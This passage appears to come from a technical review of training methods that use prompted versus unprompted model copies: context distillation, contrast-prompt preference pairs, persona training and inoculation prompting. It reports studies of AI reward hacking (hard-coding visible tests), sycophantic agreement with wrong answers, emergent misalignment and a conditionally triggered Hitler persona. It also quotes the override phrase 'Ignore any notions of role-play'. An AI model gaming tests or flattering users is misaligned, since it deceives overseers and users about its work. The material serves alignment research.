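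They also taught models invented facts with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. Off-policy students learned answers of every length quickly, while on-policy students learned the shortest first and the longest last. An on-policy student can learn the later tokens of an answer only once it has started to write the earlier ones, because until then the teacher is scoring the continuation of a different answer.

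Hao and colleagues have the teacher rewrite only the part of an attempt that went wrong, then train the student on that part. This raised performance by 5.65% on maths and 2.65% on programming over the strongest alternative in each case.

Feedback that changes with each attempt can sometimes overcome this limitation. Hübotter and colleagues selected nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 attempts. They trained the model on each problem separately, using error messages from its failed attempts. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training. For most of the hard problems they studied, the prompted copy's initial success rate was zero, so its scores were useful even when it couldn't write a solution. However, they included only problems that at least one of the methods could solve.

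### Supplying the context again

Wang and colleagues restored the original context after training in 14 settings, covering system prompts, games and maths. In eight of them, accuracy fell and the context turned many correct answers into wrong ones, though a student that has learned everything in a prompt might be expected to perform equally well with or without it.

The clearest case was Llama-3.2-3B on the medical questions. The student scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it, and adding the prompt turned 15.7% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The untrained model scored 73.2% with the same prompt, so training had made the model worse at using it.

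Wang and colleagues trace this to the loss, which controls only what the student does without the context. The student uses the same parameters with and without the context, so training also changes what it does with the context, but the loss doesn't constrain that behaviour. The context's effect may apply twice, though they did not test this. In the three-token example, the trained student gives B a probability of 0.6. If the context still doubled B's weight and halved A's, B's probability would rise to 0.83, the same as with guidance at γ = 2.

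The proportion of spoiled answers is harder to interpret in the games because the model's moves were partly random. In one version of a maze game called Frozen Lake, the student's win rate fell from 63.8% without the context to 52.6% with it. That fall is better evidence of harm than the proportion of wins that became losses when the context was added, which was 41.2%. About 47% of the wins would have become losses if the results with and without the context were unrelated.

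To prevent the damage, Wang and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

β × KL( p_θ(·|x, …) ‖ p_θ(·|c, x, …) ).

The program treats the first distribution as a constant, so this term changes only how the student behaves with the context, making it more like how the student behaves without the context. Llama-3.2-3B then scored 74.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it, and the proportion of spoiled answers fell to 1.6%. That proportion fell in 12 of the 14 settings, though each result comes from a single training run.

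The extra term works by making the model behave almost the same with and without the context, which pushes the log-ratio for that context towards zero. This is a disadvantage if the student could still learn from the context. In another version of Frozen Lake, a smaller student won 73.4% of games without the context and 86.5% with it. After training with the extra term, it won 74.5% without the context and only 70.1% with it.

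## Preference pairs generated from different prompts

On-policy self-distillation needs the teacher's probability for every token, whereas a preference pair needs only two finished responses to the same request and a label marking one as better. People or an AI judge usually supply the label, but it can also come from the prompts if one response was generated with a prompt requesting good behaviour and the other with a prompt requesting bad behaviour.

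### What the labels teach

A reward model is a network that gives each response a score, r(x, y). The usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Training raises this probability for the labelled pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write high-scoring responses, usually with a KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, needs no separate reward model. It uses

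β log [p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)]

as the score, where p_ref is normally the model before training, and adjusts the language model's weights directly. This is also the logarithm of a ratio, but it compares two sets of weights instead of two contexts.

When the label depends only on the prompt, we can work out what a reward model should learn. Suppose the preferred response always comes from the distribution p₊ and the rejected one from p₋. Given two responses a and b without their labels, the odds that a is the preferred one are

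[p₊(a) · p₋(b)] / [p₊(b) · p₋(a)].

The logarithm of these odds is the log-ratio of a minus the log-ratio of b. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the log-ratio as the score, so a perfectly trained reward model would learn the log-ratio plus a constant for each request. In the three-token example from the first section, if the prompted copy supplies the preferred response, B would be preferred in 80% of the pairs that contain both A and B.

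Such a reward model learns every feature that distinguishes the two sets of responses, whether or not it relates to quality. As in the previous section, the best policy under a KL penalty of β multiplies the log-ratio by 1/β. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is 10, so training to completion would amplify the contrast far beyond what ordinary prompting produces.

### Opposite prompts instead of a judge

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, built a full training method on such labels:

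1. Take a conversation that is waiting for the assistant's reply and make two versions. In one, a short note before the reply describes the assistant as, for example, harmless. In the other, the note says harmful.
2. Have the model continue both versions, and mark the reply from the first as preferred.
3. Train a preference model on the pairs, using about 40,000 conversations for each task.
4. Use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

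The two prompts should make the replies differ in the chosen quality but otherwise be as similar as possible, so that the replies don't differ in unrelated ways. Yang and colleagues suggest that this similarity often deserves more attention than the strength of the contrast. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) uses a milder contrast, asking for one response that merits 10 out of 10 and another that merits a lower score.

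The main alternative was reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the model writes both replies from the same prompt and then judges them. The replies are often about equally good, which makes it hard for the judge to pick the better one. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple statistical model in which the quality of replies and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The judge labels 75% of pairs correctly. By the same arithmetic, labelling by prompt reaches 75% when the two prompts' average quality differs by about 0.95 standard deviations, and 98% when it differs by 3.

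The actual labels were much noisier. Yang and colleagues checked them against a separate reward model trained on human preferences. With LLaMA-7B, the reward model agreed with 54% of the prompt-based labels for harmlessness and 68% for helpfulness, compared with 44% and 56% of the AI judge's labels. With LLaMA-30B, the figures were 60% and 74% for the prompt-based labels and 46% and 66% for the judge's.

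The next table compares LLaMA-7B models trained on the two types of data. The human scores run from 1 to 8, and each pair of scores adds up to 9.

| Model that produced the data | Task | Human score, RLCD | Human score, AI-judged | GPT-4 preferred RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Harmlessness | 5.62 | 3.38 | 84.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | Helpfulness | 5.88 | 3.12 | 85.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | Story outlines | 5.97 | 3.03 | 78.5% |
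| LLaMA-30B | Harmlessness | 4.71 | 4.29 | 60.3% |
| LLaMA-30B | Helpfulness | 4.51 | 4.49 | 47.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | Story outlines | 4.76 | 4.24 | 35.9% |

RLCD's large advantage with data from the 7B model mostly disappears with data from the 30B model. A further test points to the quality of the judge as the reason, since the 7B model could follow opposite prompts better than it could judge the results. Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs but had the model relabel them. GPT-4 preferred the version trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons at 7B, depending on the measure, but in only 36% to 55% at 30B.

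Length may also have helped RLCD. On helpfulness requests, its 7B-data model wrote 118 tokens on average, against 35 for the AI-judged version. With 30B data the averages were 108 and 85, so the length gap shrank along with the ratings gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer replies may be more helpful, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people may also prefer a longer response that only appears more helpful. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the only restriction on length was a 300-token maximum.

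### Scoring the pair by its log-ratio

A model can also score the responses after writing them. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, generate a₁ under a positive prompt c⁺ and a₂ under a negative prompt c⁻, then compute

R = log [p(a₁|c⁺, x) / p(a₁|c⁻, x)] − log [p(a₂|c⁺, x) / p(a₂|c⁻, x)].

R is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, with the negative prompt as the baseline context. If we know only that each prompt produced one of the responses, exp(R) gives the odds that the positive prompt produced a₁. A modified version of DPO pushes the two responses further apart when R is larger, up to a limit.

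With LLaMA-2-7B, the sign of R matched GPT-4's preference on 77.4% of the pairs the model generated this way. When the same model judged the pairs in words, it matched GPT-4 on only 55.5%. But on pairs from an existing dataset, the sign of R matched on 53.8%, hardly better than chance.

The formula may explain this. For self-generated pairs, the average of R is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the two prompts' response distributions, so R is usually positive and mostly repeats the label the prompts already gave. Much of the 77.4% may therefore reflect the accuracy of the prompt-based labels. When neither response came from either prompt, R only measures which one looks more like the positive prompt's output.

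The size of R is still informative. On one set of safety questions, GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's response in 35% of pairs when R was between 0 and 10, and in 80% when R was above 30.

Prompt-based labels and log-ratio scores make different errors. A prompt-based label is wrong whenever the positive prompt produces the worse response. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request when given a harmful prompt but answer it when given a harmless one. The log-ratio can reveal this mistake because refusals are more probable under the harmless prompt.

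The log-ratio's own errors are more systematic. If a stock opening is 20 times as probable under the positive prompt, it adds 3.0 to the score regardless of what follows. Small differences in wording can also add up over a long response. A reward model trained on many prompt-based labels averages out random mistakes, but it learns these systematic errors.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, with GPT-4 as the judge. The full method won 30% of comparisons against a version without the score and lost 17%, and the rest were ties. It won 53% and lost 24% against a version that generated both responses from the same prompt. Generating the responses from opposite prompts therefore mattered more than scoring them.

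### Other sources of contrast

Any setting that reliably makes responses better or worse can be used to label preference pairs. *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined six such contrasts and checked how often GPT-4 agreed with the resulting labels.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | GPT-4 agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive note before the reply, as in RLCD | Negative note | 75.5% |
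| Good example responses in the prompt | Bad examples | 76.5% |
| Model first plans a good response | Model first plans a bad one | 91.5% |
| Model with 34 billion parameters | Model with 6 billion parameters | 88.0% |
| Higher-ranked model of similar size | Lower-ranked model | 84.0% |
| Model's second draft | First draft | 55.5% |

A model trained on all six contrasts scored 19.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of chatbot responses, compared with 16.9% for RLCD. The combined method also produced six pairs per request, compared with one for RLCD, so some of the gain may come from more data.

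These accuracies measure how often the label was right, but not which differences between the responses a student will learn. When the two responses in a pair come from different models, they differ in knowledge, style and habits as well as overall quality.

### Training a persona with another model's responses

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used preference pairs to give chatbots lasting personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. They described each of the 11 personas in a constitution of about ten first-person statements.

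The preferred response came from GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model with the constitution in its system prompt. The rejected response came from the student (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) without the constitution. Unlike the students, which answer directly, GLM 4.5 Air can reason before it answers, and developers can direct that reasoning towards the persona by writing its opening words (a prefill).

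The pair is therefore not a clean contrast between two prompts, because the model and potentially the reasoning differ as well. By the earlier derivation, a reward model trained on these pairs would learn log p_GLM(y|c, x) − log p_student(y|x), which is the sum of two parts:

- log p_GLM(y|c, x) − log p_GLM(y|x), the effect of the constitution on GLM.
- log p_GLM(y|x) − log p_student(y|x), the difference between the two models without any constitution.

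DPO trains on the sum and can't separate the parts, which makes one of the findings hard to interpret. Maiya and colleagues measured which of about 150 traits each student preferred to express. The average rank correlation between the three students' preferences rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The constitution may have caused this convergence, but so may GLM's responses, which all three students had learned from.

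In a later introspection stage, each student generated 10,000 reflections on its character, such as an encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned each student on its own transcripts.

The researchers tested how firmly the personas held by adding instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 requests and training a classifier to identify the persona from the response. Models with only a system prompt often dropped the persona. Activation steering worked much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained models did best on average, and introspection improved them further.

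In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual style, and the trained model wrote the next one after the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after introspection for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

The trained models' responses were also more coherent than the prompted models' in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. But the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the preferred responses used in training, so it may be biased towards its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges risks this circularity.

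### Pairs from a single model

*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (Yu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses copies of the same model to write both responses. The prompted copy, which sees extra information such as a reference solution, writes the preferred response, and the current student writes the rejected one. Yu and colleagues argue that such pairs are more informative because the two copies stay fairly close. In their analysis, a pair's weight is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), where m is the difference between the two responses' scores. The weight is 0.25 when m is 0 but less than 0.01 when m is 5.

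Preference pairs gave average maths accuracy 0.5 to 1.1 points higher than Zhao and colleagues' method of matching the teacher's full distribution, across three Qwen3 models. The gain in tool use was 6 to 8 points, though the test had only 94 requests.

Yu and colleagues say the method aims for a policy that improves on the teacher by favouring its more valuable responses, but the labels don't indicate which responses those are. If the student matched the teacher exactly, both responses would come from the same distribution, the labels would be arbitrary and the average update would be zero. Training can therefore settle at the teacher's distribution, as it can when the student is trained to match that distribution directly.

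### Similar teachers, different students

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) also used a single model, but with on-policy distillation instead of preference pairs. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student with a constitution in its system prompt. The training was meant to make models cautious with their own resources, because a misaligned but risk-averse AI might accept modest payment for cooperating with humans instead of risking a rebellion.

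The constitutions specify exactly how cautious to be by setting the utility of gaining x dollars to −exp(−0.01x). An agent with this utility prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote 12 versions of the constitution and trained a separate student on each version for each of four base models. The table shows how often the models chose the option that this utility favours, averaged over three sets of gambles.

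| Model | Unprompted | 12 prompted teachers, range | 12 students, average | 12 students, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 83–87% | 49% | 45–54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 85–89% | 32% | 29–39% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 84–88% | 77% | 65–86% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 85–88% | 69% | 45–91% |

All four models followed the constitutions about equally well when they could read them, so the differences between the students arose in training. The effect of the constitutions' wording also arose in training. Some versions describe what the agent is like ("I am risk-averse"), and others describe procedures to follow in certain situations. Gemma-4-31B's teachers averaged about 86.5% with both kinds, but its students averaged about 80% with the descriptions and 57% with the procedures, a difference that a developer would have missed by comparing the constitutions only as prompts.

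Gemma-4-31B's students scored much higher than Qwen3.8-27B's, even though they matched their teachers less closely during training. At the last step, the average reverse KL per token was between 0.020 and 0.026 for Gemma and between 0.010 and 0.016 for Qwen. The training requests were open-ended situations, not menus of gambles. Qwen's students may have matched their teachers on those requests without applying the same caution to the menus, or the constitution may have changed Qwen's answers to the open-ended requests less than it changed Gemma's. The trainable adapter also skipped some of Qwen's attention layers, which may have limited what its students could learn.

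Scores also depended on the format of the test. Dhoot and colleagues embedded similar decisions in longer documents, tool calls, verbal descriptions of risk and budget allocations. They also left out the benchmark's system prompt, which told models to think briefly and not to explain their calculations. The best student from each Qwen model averaged at least 90% on these tests, higher than its own prompted teacher. The Qwen students had therefore learned more than their scores on the menus suggest.

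A control constitution described a person who looks after a small town's mineral collection and contained nothing about risk. Students trained with it gained 0 to 13 points on the gambles, while the two Gemma models gained an average of 68 and 55 points with the risk-averse constitutions. Most of Gemma's improvement therefore depended on the constitution's content, not just on training with a persona in the teacher's prompt.

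But Gemma-4-31B's highest-scoring student had not learned the specified degree of caution. In a test where accepting the favourable gamble was always the right choice, it declined on all 64 questions, while its prompted teacher accepted every time.

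## Training with the prompt on and testing with it off: inoculation prompting

A model trained on example answers learns everything the answers have in common, including habits the developer doesn't want. Inoculation prompting is meant to keep the model from learning those habits. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples with an added prompt that asks for the unwanted habit, and removes the prompt after training. Context distillation has the opposite aim, since it trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one.

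### French without the capitals

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in French, but every answer in the training data is also in capital letters. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, built such a dataset from 5,000 general instructions. One answer, a haiku about summer, begins "LE SOLEIL D'ÉTÉ RÉCHAUFFE TOUT". They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B on this data with the system prompt "You write every response in ALL CAPS" and another copy without it, then tested both with a standard prompt that mentioned neither trait.

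| Model | French score (0–100) | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2 | 4.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.5 | 90.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the inoculation prompt | 53.3 | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuning on French in normal case | 67.1 | 4.6% |

The prompt prevented nearly all the capitals. The French score also rose, though not to the level of a model trained on clean data.

The prompt works by leaving the model less to learn. Fine-tuning pushes up the logit of each training token by an amount proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model gives capitals a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.95 with it. The push towards capitals is proportional to 0.99 without the prompt and 0.05 with it. The prompt doesn't mention French, so the push towards French is about the same in both cases. Because the model uses the same weights with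 and without the prompt, most of what it learns about French should remain when the prompt is removed.

The loss on a training answer is minus its log-probability, so adding the prompt lowers the initial loss by the answer's log-ratio. Ideally, the training answers have a high log-ratio that comes entirely from the unwanted trait.

### The first experiments

Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model often used capitals but almost never Spanish on general requests once the prompt was removed. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, it spoke Spanish and almost never used capitals.

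When they repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B, the wording of the test prompt affected how much of the wanted trait appeared. The model inoculated against Spanish gave capitalised English answers 35% of the time under "You are a helpful assistant" and 75% of the time when the prompt also included "Be concise".

Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes misaligned in unrelated situations. The training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated this in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) or unpopular tastes in art and music. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it when tested without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described general malice and not the coding habit. A placebo prompt about writing code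 did not protect against emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* similarly reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) focuses on whether a model can still learn a useful skill from flawed data. The table's last column gives the correlation, across the prompts tested, between how strongly a prompt brought out the unwanted trait before training and how well it prevented the trait afterwards.

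| Model | Wanted skill | Unwanted trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | Writing Python functions | Hard-coding the answer to the visible test | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance | 0.90 |
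| Qwen 2 7B base | Writing persuasive replies | Toxicity | 0.69 |

They also trained Qwen 2 7B base on programs that all hard-coded the answer. For two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, probably because even the cheating programs taught it Python syntax and how to follow the instructions.

Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the divisor task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Prompts that asked for praise reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers.

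### Predicting which prompts work

Wichers and colleagues explain the correlations with a simple model. For any trait, let T₀ be its level in the untrained model without the prompt, T_c its level with the prompt, and T\* the level that the training data rewards. They assume that training brings the prompted level all the way to T\*, a change of T\* − T_c. If a fraction k of this change carries over to the unprompted model, the trait's final level without the prompt is

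T_final = T₀ + k(T\* − T_c).

When k = 1, this becomes

T_final = T\* − (T_c − T₀).

Ordinary fine-tuning would give T\*. The term in brackets is the prompted-minus-unprompted difference in the untrained model, so this difference is how much the prompt reduces the trait compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer can measure it for many candidate prompts before training, by looking at the trait in generated answers instead of log-probabilities.

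Suppose the untrained model writes 5% of its answers in capitals without the prompt and 95% with it, and all the training answers are in capitals. The formula predicts 5 + (100 − 95) = 10% after training. If all the training answers are also in French, and the untrained model writes 1% of its answers in French with or without the prompt, the formula predicts 1 + (100 − 1) = 100% for French.

A perfect inoculation prompt would thus raise the unwanted trait at least to the level that the data rewards. If k = 1, it would also not raise the wanted trait. If k = 0.5, the French in the example reaches only about 50%, and no prompt could fully preserve it, because the prompted level of French would have to start below zero.

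They tested the formula by having GPT-4.1 mini answer about 1,700 instructions in a way that showed two traits at once, then training it on those answers. When the goal was to teach playfulness but not brevity, inoculation kept nearly all of the playfulness and removed nearly all of the brevity. When the gowas to teach empathy but not playfulness, inoculation removed both, because asking for a playful answer had already made the model more empathetic before training. Across 32 combinations of traits, prompts and datasets, k stayed close to 1 but fell slightly for the largest changes.

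Tan and colleagues provide separate evidence that an inoculation prompt works through the behaviour it brings out. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told "You are Alice", then fine-tuned it on German answers with that prompt. The model didn't start speaking German under other prompts, but it did when they skipped the first stage. A similar experiment that linked Alice to capitals worked less well.

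The formula also suggests a different explanation of why the method works. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, the forum post about Wichers and colleagues' work, a project member said the original theory was that the prompt made cheating count as following instructions. The member now thought the prompt worked by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training would not strengthen the bad behaviour.

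But the predictions are far from exact. Three prompts in the divisor task brought out a lot of agreement before training and still worked poorly. No prompt made the untrained Qwen 2 base model hard-code answers, yet several of those prompts protected it, which is harder to explain. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, suggest that a model may learn early in training to associate the prompt with the unwanted trait, which removes the need to learn the trait more generally. This association could not be detected by testing the model before training.

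These experiments all used fine-tuning on fixed answers. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from production reinforcement learning in which the method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts worked well there, whereas fine-tuning on fixed answers needed quite specific ones. This is plausibly because in reinforcement learning the prompted model writes the training responses itself, so the prompt already makes them likely. But the prompt can also lead the model to try more hacks.

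### The trait behind the prompt

An inoculated model can still show the unwanted trait, sometimes in response to a prompt that doesn't ask for it. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code presented as teaching material, which works much like an inoculation prompt. The system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" then caused some misaligned answers, although it caused none in the original model. For the 2026 conference version of *Inoculation Prompting*, they changed the title to say that the method can "reduce" the expression of traits rather than "suppress" them.

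Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied training data that led models to identify as Adolf Hitler. After training with one inoculation prompt, no model identified as Hitler in the ordinary test, but 90% of answers did so when the prompt was restored. A different inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6%. The rate rose significantly under "Adopt a HHH LLM character", which asks for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. That prompt shares two words with the inoculation prompt but means nearly the opposite.

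Shared words only partly explain why some prompts bring the trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's internal activations under different prompts. The trait came back most strongly under prompts that produced activations similar to those during training, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

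A learned token can replace the English prompt, so users have no phrase to copy. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained such a token on the frozen model and removed it before deployment. The method worked for reward hacking but failed for sycophancy and harassment, and they conclude that it hides the behaviour without deleting it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) also used a learned token in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, where related cues such as "quarantine" and "sandbox" raised misalignment from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51.

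### Losing the wanted trait

When a model is trained with a fixed prompt, everything it learns can become conditional on that prompt being present. Riché and Warncke examined this in seven setups by adding irrelevant statements, such as a fact about honey, to the training prompts. In several setups, these statements also suppressed traits when the model was tested without them, occasionally as much as a real inoculation prompt did. But in the Spanish and capitals setup, they made both traits generalise better. Each result comes from a single training run.

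In the formula, a trait that depends on the training prompt has a low k. This dependence would weaken wanted and unwanted traits alike, and Riché and Warncke often found that fixed inoculation prompts weakened both. Using thousands of rephrasings instead of one prompt restored much of the wanted trait, but in most setups it also brought back some of the unwanted trait. Part of a fixed prompt's apparent success may therefore come from the change in prompt between training and testing.

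Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found that inoculation suppressed accompanying traits more strongly when the training loss included the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's.

A prompt can also describe the training data too completely. If it asks for exactly the behaviour in the answers, the model has almost nothing left to learn, so both the wanted and unwanted traits stay low. Riché and Warncke suspect that several published prompts do this, including one that asks for code tailored to the visible test.

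Inoculation also doesn't teach the good behavior that should replace the bad one. In Wichers and colleagues' training data for the divisor task, the users were always right, so the model never saw an example of a user being corrected. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a rebuilt version of the task, inoculation rarely led models to correct a false claim.

### An adapter in place of the prompt

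Some traits are hard to bring out with any prompt, either because the model refuses or because it lacks the ability. Riché and colleagues therefore replaced the prompt with a set of added weights, called an inoculation adapter. They trained this adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait, froze it, and attached it to the model while a second adapter learned from the mixed data. After training, they removed the first adapter and kept the second. The protection now comes from removing weights instead of a prompt, so a user can't restore what was removed by typing.

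In one test, a model trained on French answers encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, and the goal was for it to learn French but not the cipher. The model couldn't use the cipher on request, and inoculation prompting didn't stop it from learning the cipher. With inoculation adapters, the model learned plain French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw unencoded French in training. The adapters also suppressed hate speech, which the original model refused to produce when prompted, and partly suppressed sycophancy in a model that followed instructions poorly.

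Averaged over nine setups, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits more than inoculation prompting did, but retained less of the wanted ones. Two versions with trainable gates, which control how strongly the adapter acts, retained more but suppressed less. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of any overall advantage is uncertain. A random adapter of the same size had about the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests the protection depends on the trait the adapter carries.

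The difference in accidental triggers was clearer. In three setups, prompts that negated the inoculation prompt or shared its keywords brought out the unwanted trait in models trained with inoculation prompting. The basic adapter created no new triggers of this kind, but the gated versions created some.

### A few clean examples

Dymkiewicz and colleagues used the inoculation prompt on only some of the training examples. Their method, stratified inoculation, needs a small set of clean answers that show only the wanted trait, 5% of the data in the main experiments. They repeated these answers to fill 25% of the training positions and paired them with varied prompts, including neutral instructions, unrelated facts and explicit rejections of the inoculation prompt. All other answers kept the inoculation prompt. This gave the model evidence that the wanted trait should appear in many contexts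 and the unwanted trait only under the inoculation prompt.

The next table shows the average level of the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100, under six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for it. Ordinary inoculation used the same clean examples but added the inoculation prompt to them too.

| Unwanted trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | All-clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
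| Capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Stratified inoculation also scored higher on the wanted trait in five of the six setups, although two of those differences were within the margin of error. For the three kinds of harmful advice, it reduced emergent misalignment from 28.5% to 12.6% (financial), from 11.0% to 2.1% (sports) and from 29.3% to 10.6% (medical).

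A developer with clean examples could also discard the flawed data. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained only on the clean 5%, repeated for the same number of steps, the models retained 91% of the wanted trait on a normalised scale, compared with 97% for stratified inoculation. They also showed less of the unwanted traits, at 5% compared with 12%. But nearly half of the answers from the financial models were too garbled or uncertain to score, so these averages make training only on clean data look better than it was.

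After stratified inoculation, prompts can still bring out the trait. In the French example, the original inoculation prompt produced 90.6% capitals, while other requests for capitals produced only 14.0% on average. Replacing up to half of the answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones reduced this effect roughly in proportion. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained models to show the trait only when the prompt contained a password, and wrong passwords brought out much less of it than the correct one.

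## What the difference identifies and what it does not

In some inoculation experiments, irrelevant sentences in the training prompt suppressed a trait about as much as a real inoculation prompt did. Their meaning had nothing to do with the trait, so it can't have caused the suppression. The difference between a prompted and an unprompted copy may likewise come from something other than the instruction's meaning, which is a problem for any method that attributes the difference to that meaning.

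### What the comparison holds fixed

There are good reasons to read the difference as the causal effect of adding the context. A researcher can run one network on the same request and the same prefix (the part of the response already written), once with the context and once without. The weights, request and prefix are identical, so any change in the next-token distribution must come from the change in the input. The researcher also sees the exact probabilities, so there is no sampling error. Medical trials, by contrast, compare groups of patients because a doctor can't give one patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment and observe both outcomes.

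The difference between the prompted and unprompted copies gives the total effect of one prompt, in its exact wording, on one distribution. A broader claim, such as that a prompt makes a model more cautious, requires an average over many requests and depends on which requests the researcher chose. The difference is also weaker evidence of the prompt's effect when the copies no longer share weights, as when a teacher keeps the original weights while the student trains.

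The total effect of the string still reflects more than the instruction's meaning. Besides the length, format and implied situation mentioned in the first section, a system prompt has a topic and a tone, and it moves the request further from the start of the input. The context is therefore a bundled treatment, a set of changes that always occur together.

Parts of the bundle can have large effects of their own. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models up to 160 rules to follow at once, in four formats, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. With 160 rules, placement mattered at least as much as format in four of the models. But the same change of placement helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth, so no single correction would work for all of them.

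The order of items in the context can also matter. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) studied whether text about one model's preferences lets another model reproduce its choices on 110 either-or questions. In one condition, the text listed the first model's choices on other questions, always with the chosen option first. The second model picked up the ordering, and its match with the first model fell by 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a randomised order and a new selection of questions, the drop was 0.043.

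### The situation a context implies

Suppose a system prompt asks for British spelling and a user asks for the rules of football. The instruction is only about spelling, but it also suggests that the user is British. Assume that the model would explain soccer to 90% of British users and 30% of others, and that the instruction raises the probability of a British user from 20% to 80%. The probability of an answer about soccer then rises from

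0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

An answer about soccer gets a log-ratio of 0.62, none of which comes from the request about spelling. More generally, if s stands for the possible situations,

p(y|c,x) = Σ p(s|c,x) · p(y|c,s,x).

The context can change the response through either factor, and the log-ratio contains only their combined effect.

Matching the form of two prompts doesn't remove this problem. In *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-3 predict the star ratings of reviews under three prompts with similar structure, wording and length. One implied that the reviewer had chosen a rating and then justified it, another that the reviewer had written the review before choosing a rating, and the third that an outsider was guessing the rating. Accuracy was similar under all three, but the model was much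 more certain under the prompt where the rating came first. The entropy of its predictions averaged 0.33 under that prompt, about half its value under the other two.

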